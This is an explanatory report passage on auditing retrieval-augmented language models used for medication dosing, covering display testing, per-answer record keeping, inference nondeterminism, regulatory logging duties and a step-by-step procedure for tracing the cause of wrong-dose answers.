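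Working conditions may also affect whether clinicians check answers. In interviews for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, trainee general practitioners in Germany said that having few colleagues to ask made language models more useful, but also made it more tempting to accept answers without cross-checking. Most had seen hallucinations such as fabricated references, and three recalled nearly being swayed too much by an answer. Most still insisted that the decision remained theirs.

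### When visible evidence creates unearned trust

These findings suggest that showing more evidence could do harm, because random citations can raise trust and highlights can make readers more likely to accept wrong answers. Explanations can also mislead. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, showing the reasons for an AI recommendation doesn't consistently reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong advice.

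Hiding the evidence would not solve this, because the same review reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. The better response is to make gaps in the evidence as visible as the evidence itself. A display can do this in several ways:

- It shows a citation only after software has confirmed that the quoted words are in the identified version.
- It marks unsupported claims as prominently as supported ones.
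- It takes highlights from the stored passage, including any conditions, and doesn't let the model choose them freely.
- It asks the prescriber to confirm the patient's eGFR before copying a dose into an order.

The last measure adds work to every order, so a hospital should reserve it for decisions where an error could cause serious harm. All four are reasonable precautions, but they need testing with the people who will use them.

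Such a test has to report results for correct and wrong answers separately, because an average can hide the danger. If $w$ is the share of answers that are wrong, readers' overall accuracy is

$$(1-w) \times \text{correct answers accepted} + w \times \text{wrong answers rejected}$$

where both terms are rates. Suppose 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and a hospital compares two displays:

| Display | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Overall accuracy | Errors that get through |
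|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain links | 80% | 70% | 79.5% | 15 |
| Highlights | 90% | 50% | 88.0% | 25 |

In this invented example, highlights raise overall accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, but readers miss ten more errors. If those errors are wrong doses, the highlighted display is more dangerous despite its higher overall accuracy.

To find out which case applies, the hospital could give its own pharmacists realistic answers with planted errors, such as the 25 mg claim, a missing eGFR range and a dose from version 3. Each pharmacist would use every display, with different answers for each, and the order would vary between pharmacists. The hospital would record how many errors they catch, how many correct answers they reject and how long they take. It would need about 90 judgements of wrong answers for each display to reliably detect an improvement from 50% to 70% of errors caught, and more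 if a few pharmacists make most of the judgements. The pharmacists should work at their normal pace, because a display might help only when they have more time than a busy dispensary allows.

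## Recording answers and finding the cause of errors

Even careful pharmacists will miss some wrong answers, and a hospital may not learn of them for months. By then, the system may have changed so much that nobody can work out what caused the error.

### How a correct citation becomes untraceable

Suppose that on 10 April 2026 the system gives the 50 mg maximum for medicine X and correctly cites passage 1,742, from version 4 of the label. If someone later saves version 5 over the old file, the hospital no longer has the cited text. It can probably get an old drug label from a public archive, but old versions of its own treatment guidelines may not exist anywhere else.

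Rebuilding the index can break a citation even if every file is kept. New splitting software divides the files into different passages and renumbers them, so a citation to passage 1,742 might now lead to text about storage temperatures instead of the text originally cited.

After a model is replaced, people can still read its citations, but they can no longer test whether it relied on the label, because the test requires changing the source and asking the same model again. A hospital that uses a provider's model may not control when the provider retires it.

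### What to record for each answer

The system should save the following when it answers, since some of it will be impossible to recover later.

| Item | What it allows later |
|---|---|
| Question, time and user | Finding the answers given while a document was wrong or missing |
| Index version and search filters | Checking which documents the search could have found |
| Retrieved passages, with document versions and hashes | Finding the same text and confirming that nobody has changed it |
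| The model's exact input, with the passages in order | Checking what reached the model after packing |
| Model, prompt version and settings | Repeating the question, and finding other answers affected by a faulty prompt |
| The model's output and the text displayed | Distinguishing the model's errors from errors in the display software |
| Links between claims and passages | Checking each claim, and finding every claim that cites a withdrawn document |
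| Results of automatic checks | Finding out whether a check missed the error or never ran |
| Reviewer's action | Finding out whether someone accepted, corrected or rejected the answer |

When a check didn't run, the record should contain an empty value and the reason. Ozturk and Aydiner require this in their specification because a zero or a default score would look like a real measurement.

Ordinary monitoring software may collect only part of this. OpenTelemetry, a widely used logging standard, has conventions for generative AI that cover the model, its settings and the number of tokens. Ozturk and Aydiner point out that these conventions don't cover whether the evidence supports each claim.

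### Storage and privacy

These records take up little storage space. An input of 8,000 tokens is roughly 32 kilobytes, and the other items might bring each record to 40 kilobytes. At 1,000 answers a day, the records would total about 15 gigabytes a year.

Copies of the index can take up more space than the answer records. If each vector has 1,024 four-byte numbers, the vectors for a million passages need about 4 gigabytes, and weekly copies would add more than 200 gigabytes a year. A hospital could keep fewer copies and lose only the ability to repeat some old searches exactly, because the records already contain the passages behind each answer.

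Privacy is the harder problem because a question about, say, a frail patient with an eGFR of 38 contains health information, and users may also type in a name. It is better to replace the name with a code and let only a few people see which patient it belongs to than to remove all identifying details. Removing them would protect the patient, but the hospital couldn't find out who received a wrong dose.

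Deleting a patient's details can conflict with protecting the record against tampering. If one hash covers the whole record, removing the question changes the hash and makes the record look altered. Instead, the system can hash each field separately and sign the list of hashes. It should add a random value to each field before hashing, because otherwise someone could work out a deleted eGFR by hashing every plausible number. Deleting the field and its random value then removes the information, and the rest of the record can still be verified.

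Deletion also has to include every copy. Ozturk and Aydiner report removing withdrawn material from the part of their system that answers questions, but have not established that it is gone from every store, backup and derived file.

### Rerunning an answer and reconstructing its evidence

Asking the same question again is an unreliable way to check an old answer, even if the documents, prompt and model are unchanged.

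In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test of a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The team sent it the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero, a setting at which the model always chooses the most probable next token. The responses should have been identical, but the model produced 80 different ones, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

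The differences came from rounding. Computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of the steps can change the result:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0 \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1$$

In the first sum, 0.1 is too small to change the stored value of such a large number, so it is lost. A server usually processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change how it splits up the long sums inside the model. The resulting differences are normally tiny, but they can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and it then generates every later token from different preceding text.

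Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that their order no longer depends on the number of requests, and all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test with a smaller model, the new method took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, software for running language models, built on this work to offer repeatable output.

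A hospital that runs its own model could use this method, but one that rents a model depends on the provider. According to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, changing the number or version of the graphics processors can also change a model's responses. Reproducing an exact answer several years later might therefore require the old hardware.

An investigator can reconstruct the evidence without running the model, by finding the passages listed in the record, comparing their hashes and reading what the model received on 10 April. Rerunning the model helps to find out how the system tends to behave, but this takes many repetitions.

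Ozturk and Aydiner similarly distinguish repeating an answer from repeating the checks on its record. They wrote two programs, in Python and TypeScript, that perform the same six checks. The programs produced identical verdicts on two artificial records, though both programs came from the same organisation.

The proposed recoverability tests would measure how often a reviewer can retrieve the recorded evidence and how often a search with the recorded settings finds it again, immediately and after an update.

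### How a signed record can describe a wrong answer

A valid signature on a record shows only that nobody has changed the record since the system signed it. Even if an answer accurately cites version 3 of the label and every field in its record is true, the patient can still get too high a dose.

A record can also contain a misleading measurement. Ozturk and Aydiner tested whether a support score that counts shared words could separate claims their sources didn't address from claims their sources contradicted. It ranked the two groups almost exactly backwards, probably because a contradicting passage shares most of the claim's words, as "maximum 50 mg daily" does with "maximum 60 mg daily". In an October 2026 review, one of the two reported that the live system still recorded this score and labelled it "measured". The label is accurate because the software did compute the score, but a reader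 could easily take it as evidence that the source supports the claim.

A reviewer also may not be able to check everything behind a valid signature. Ozturk and Aydiner examined one record from their live system as an operator would see it. The signature check passed, but three other checks failed and the programs could not perform the remaining two.

Signing each record separately doesn't reveal deletions. If someone deletes the record of a wrong answer, the signatures on the other records remain valid. Including the previous record's hash in each new record makes a gap visible, provided that someone outside the system regularly receives the latest hash. Otherwise, a person who controls the system could rebuild the chain to hide the gap.

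### What happened when the records were missing

Tokatlı (2026), in *HepDecide*, describes a prototype that estimates a patient's risk of liver disease and uses RAG with European and American guidelines to write a report for the physician. During development, three liver specialists rated the reports blind, and software scored the quality of the text. But nobody had kept the individual outputs and scores, the rated cases or the specialists' records. Tokatlı therefore withdrew the results and makes no claim about how often the generated text is wrong.

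An audit of the other results shows that much depends on which records a team keeps. The prediction models are scored on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Original result | What survived | What the audit established |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 for one-year survival with liver cancer | The model, the data table and the settings that split the patients into groups | The score was reproducible, but copies of the same patient may have been in both the training and test data |
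| 0.90 for inflammation in fatty liver disease | The model and a results figure, but not the test patients' identities | Nobody could recalculate the score |
| 0.98 for cirrhosis | The training output, but not the original data tables or individual predictions | The run did produce this score, but nobody could check it |
| Quality of the generated reports | The training examples and training log, but no answers or ratings | Tokatlı withdrew the results |

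The survival model had the most complete records, which confirmed its score but also revealed a reason to doubt it. For the generated reports, even the search settings are uncertain. The released code gives the model two passages and an earlier configuration used six, but Tokatlı could not link the earlier configuration to the reported evaluation. The index was also missing, although the vectors for its roughly 3,500 passages would have taken up only about 15 megabytes.

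The patient data were public, so Tokatlı could train and test new prediction models. The specialists' ratings could not be fixed, because the reports they had rated were gone and a new evaluation would cover new reports.

Ozturk and Aydiner had a similar problem when they compared two sizes of a model, which scored 8.0% and 8.8%. They later found that the scoring software accepted false matches. They couldn't rescore the answers with corrected software because the necessary outputs were missing, so the comparison doesn't show whether the larger model was better.

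### What law and standards require

Whether an organisation has to keep such records depends largely on what the system does. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the European Commission's *Article 12*, the logs must help people identify risks, monitor the product after its release and monitor its operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. It doesn't mention retrieved passages or document versions, so a developer's logs could meet the requirement but lack the detail needed to explain why the system gave a wrong dose.

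This duty doesn't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and set two start dates:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include emergency patient triage.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws. These include medical devices, as National Law Review notes.

A dosing assistant would probably fall under the later date if it is a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. A tool that only helps staff search regulations is unlikely to be high-risk. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission can also limit specific duties where product law already offers equivalent protection, so the requirements for medical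 devices could change before 2028.

As adopted in 2024, the Act requires organisations to keep these logs for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. A hospital should keep them longer, because a dosing error may go unnoticed for more than six months.

In the United States, Part 11 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers electronic records that other FDA rules require, such as records of drug manufacturing and many clinical trial records. It calls for time-stamped audit trails that show who created, changed or deleted an entry and preserve the earlier content. Electronic signatures must show the signer's name, the time and the meaning of the signature, such as approval.

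Part 11 would generally not cover a hospital's answer about medicine X, but it could cover a manufacturer's RAG-assisted report on a faulty batch. The regulation dates from 1997 and has no specific rules for prompts or retrieved passages, so the manufacturer has to decide whether these belong in the required record. The FDA's decision support guidance concerns what a clinician can review when using the software, so it doesn't help with this decision.

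Tracing each sentence to an approved report, as Pandey recommends, doesn't show what the model received or what an employee changed before signing.

The EU has separate rules on good manufacturing practice (GMP) for medicines. According to the software company Scilife, Annex 11, which dates from 2011, still governs computerised systems. NSF's *Revised EU- PIC/S GMP on Documentation, Computer Systems and AI* (2025) reports that regulators published a draft replacement on 7 July 2025, together with a new Annex 22 on AI. Under the draft Annex 22, which covers AI in critical applications such as accepting or rejecting tablets, manufacturers should not use language models for these applications.

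Annex 22 is not yet in force. GMP Publishing's *European GMP regulations ongoing changes and what lies ahead* reports that regulators have finished reviewing the comments on it. Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* still described it as a draft in November 2026. Scilife reports that the European Medicines Agency held a workshop on adaptive and probabilistic AI in mid-2026, so the position on language models could still change.

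Hospitals can also exchange health records using Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a technical standard from the organisation HL7. Some laws require its use. FHIR's Provenance resource, which follows the same W3C model as PROV-O, records who or what produced an item, when, and from which sources. In Release 4, it can mark a source as a quotation or a derivation. A separate resource, AuditEvent, records events such as someone opening a patient's file.

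A Provenance resource normally describes a whole item, such as a report, so a hospital would have to add the links between individual claims and passages. Using FHIR doesn't guarantee that a system records provenance. Tokatlı formats HepDecide's inputs, risk scores and reports as three types of FHIR resource, none of which is Provenance. Tokatlı also proposes an audit log of every request but has not verified that it works.

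### A procedure for finding the cause

When a RAG system gives a wrong answer, its users often can't tell whether it failed to find the right information or found it and misinterpreted it. Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2025) report this problem in *RAGTrace*, based on interviews with four AI researchers and eight specialists from other fields. Six of seven specialists didn't clearly understand how RAG retrieves information. Ten of the 12 participants said they had no effective way to deal with hallucinations. One compared answers from several models, which can show that the models disagree but not why.

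Twelve people are too few to estimate how common these problems are, but the difficulty is understandable because the same wrong dose can result from a missing file, a poor search or an inaccurate paraphrase. Cheng and colleagues built a visual tool that sorts failures into four groups: failed retrieval, ambiguous prompts, errors in writing, and faults in the sources or in the test itself. Because the test can be at fault, it is useful to confirm that the answer is wrong before looking for a cause.

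The procedure below distinguishes errors caused by outdated documents from errors with other causes. An investigator should apply it to each claim, starting by identifying the document that should have supplied the answer.

| Question | Where to look | Possible repair if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the right document in the collection? | Document list and loading dates | Load the document |
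| 2. Was it current, with older versions marked as superseded? | Validity dates and status | Correct the dates |
| 3. Did the search retrieve the right passage? | List of retrieved passages | Change the filters, splitting or ranking |
| 4. Did the passage reach the model? | The model's exact input | Repair the packing software |
| 5. Did the model use it? | Repeated tests with an altered source | Change the prompt or model, or insert the text by lookup |
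| 6. Did the answer represent it correctly? | The claim beside the passage | Restrict what the model may reword or add |

Following this order saves work because the investigator can answer the first four questions from saved records, while the fifth requires access to the same model and the sixth requires someone who knows the subject. Errors before the writing stage can also be common, as they were in the FDA team's test of its guidance search. If the model is no longer available, the investigator can skip the fifth question and still answer the sixth.

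Take the original answer, "The maximum dose is 50 mg daily, and 25 mg is recommended in frail patients [label]". With invented but plausible records, the investigation might go like this:

| Question | "50 mg daily" | "25 mg is recommended in frail patients" |
|---|---|---|
| 1. In the collection? | Yes, in the label | Yes, the guideline covers frail patients but gives no figure |
| 2. Current? | Yes, version 4 | Yes |
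| 3. Retrieved? | Yes, ranked first | Yes, ranked third |
| 4. Delivered? | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Used? | Yes, the answer follows a change to the label | Yes, the lower dose disappears without the guideline |
| 6. Correctly represented? | Yes, for this patient | No |

For the fifth question, the investigator runs the original input and each altered version 20 times, because a single rerun could differ by chance. Lowering the label's maximum to 40 mg changes the first figure to 40 mg in nearly every run. It also changes the dose for frail patients from 25 mg to 20 mg in most runs, which suggests that the model is halving the label's maximum. If that dose had stayed at 25 mg, it would more likely have come from the model's training.

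The model already had the right passages, so the error arose when it wrote the answer, and better search wouldn't have helped. Inserting doses only by lookup would prevent the 25 mg error, but someone would still have to check the strength of the advice.

Now suppose the answer was "No dose adjustment at an eGFR of 38 [label]", based on version 3. Version 4 took effect on 1 March 2026, and the hospital loaded it on 20 March. The same wrong answer could have at least three causes:

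| What the investigator finds | First question with the answer no | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician asked on 10 March, before version 4 was in the collection | 1 | Load new labels by the day they take effect |
| The clinician asked on 10 April, but version 3 had no end date, so it still looked current | 2 | Enter the end date and check other replaced labels |
| The clinician asked on 10 April and the dates were right, but the search ignored them and found only version 3 | 3 | Filter by date before ranking |

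Checking whether the cited sources support the answer would miss all three causes, and changing the model or the prompt would probably not help. Tokatlı warns that if nobody rebuilds the index when guidelines change, a system will keep citing superseded advice in fully confident terms. Each hospital therefore needs a named person responsible for updates.

After fixing the fault, the hospital should search its records for other answers since 1 March that used version 3, leaving out questions about earlier dates. It can then contact the prescribers and find out whether any patients received too high a dose.
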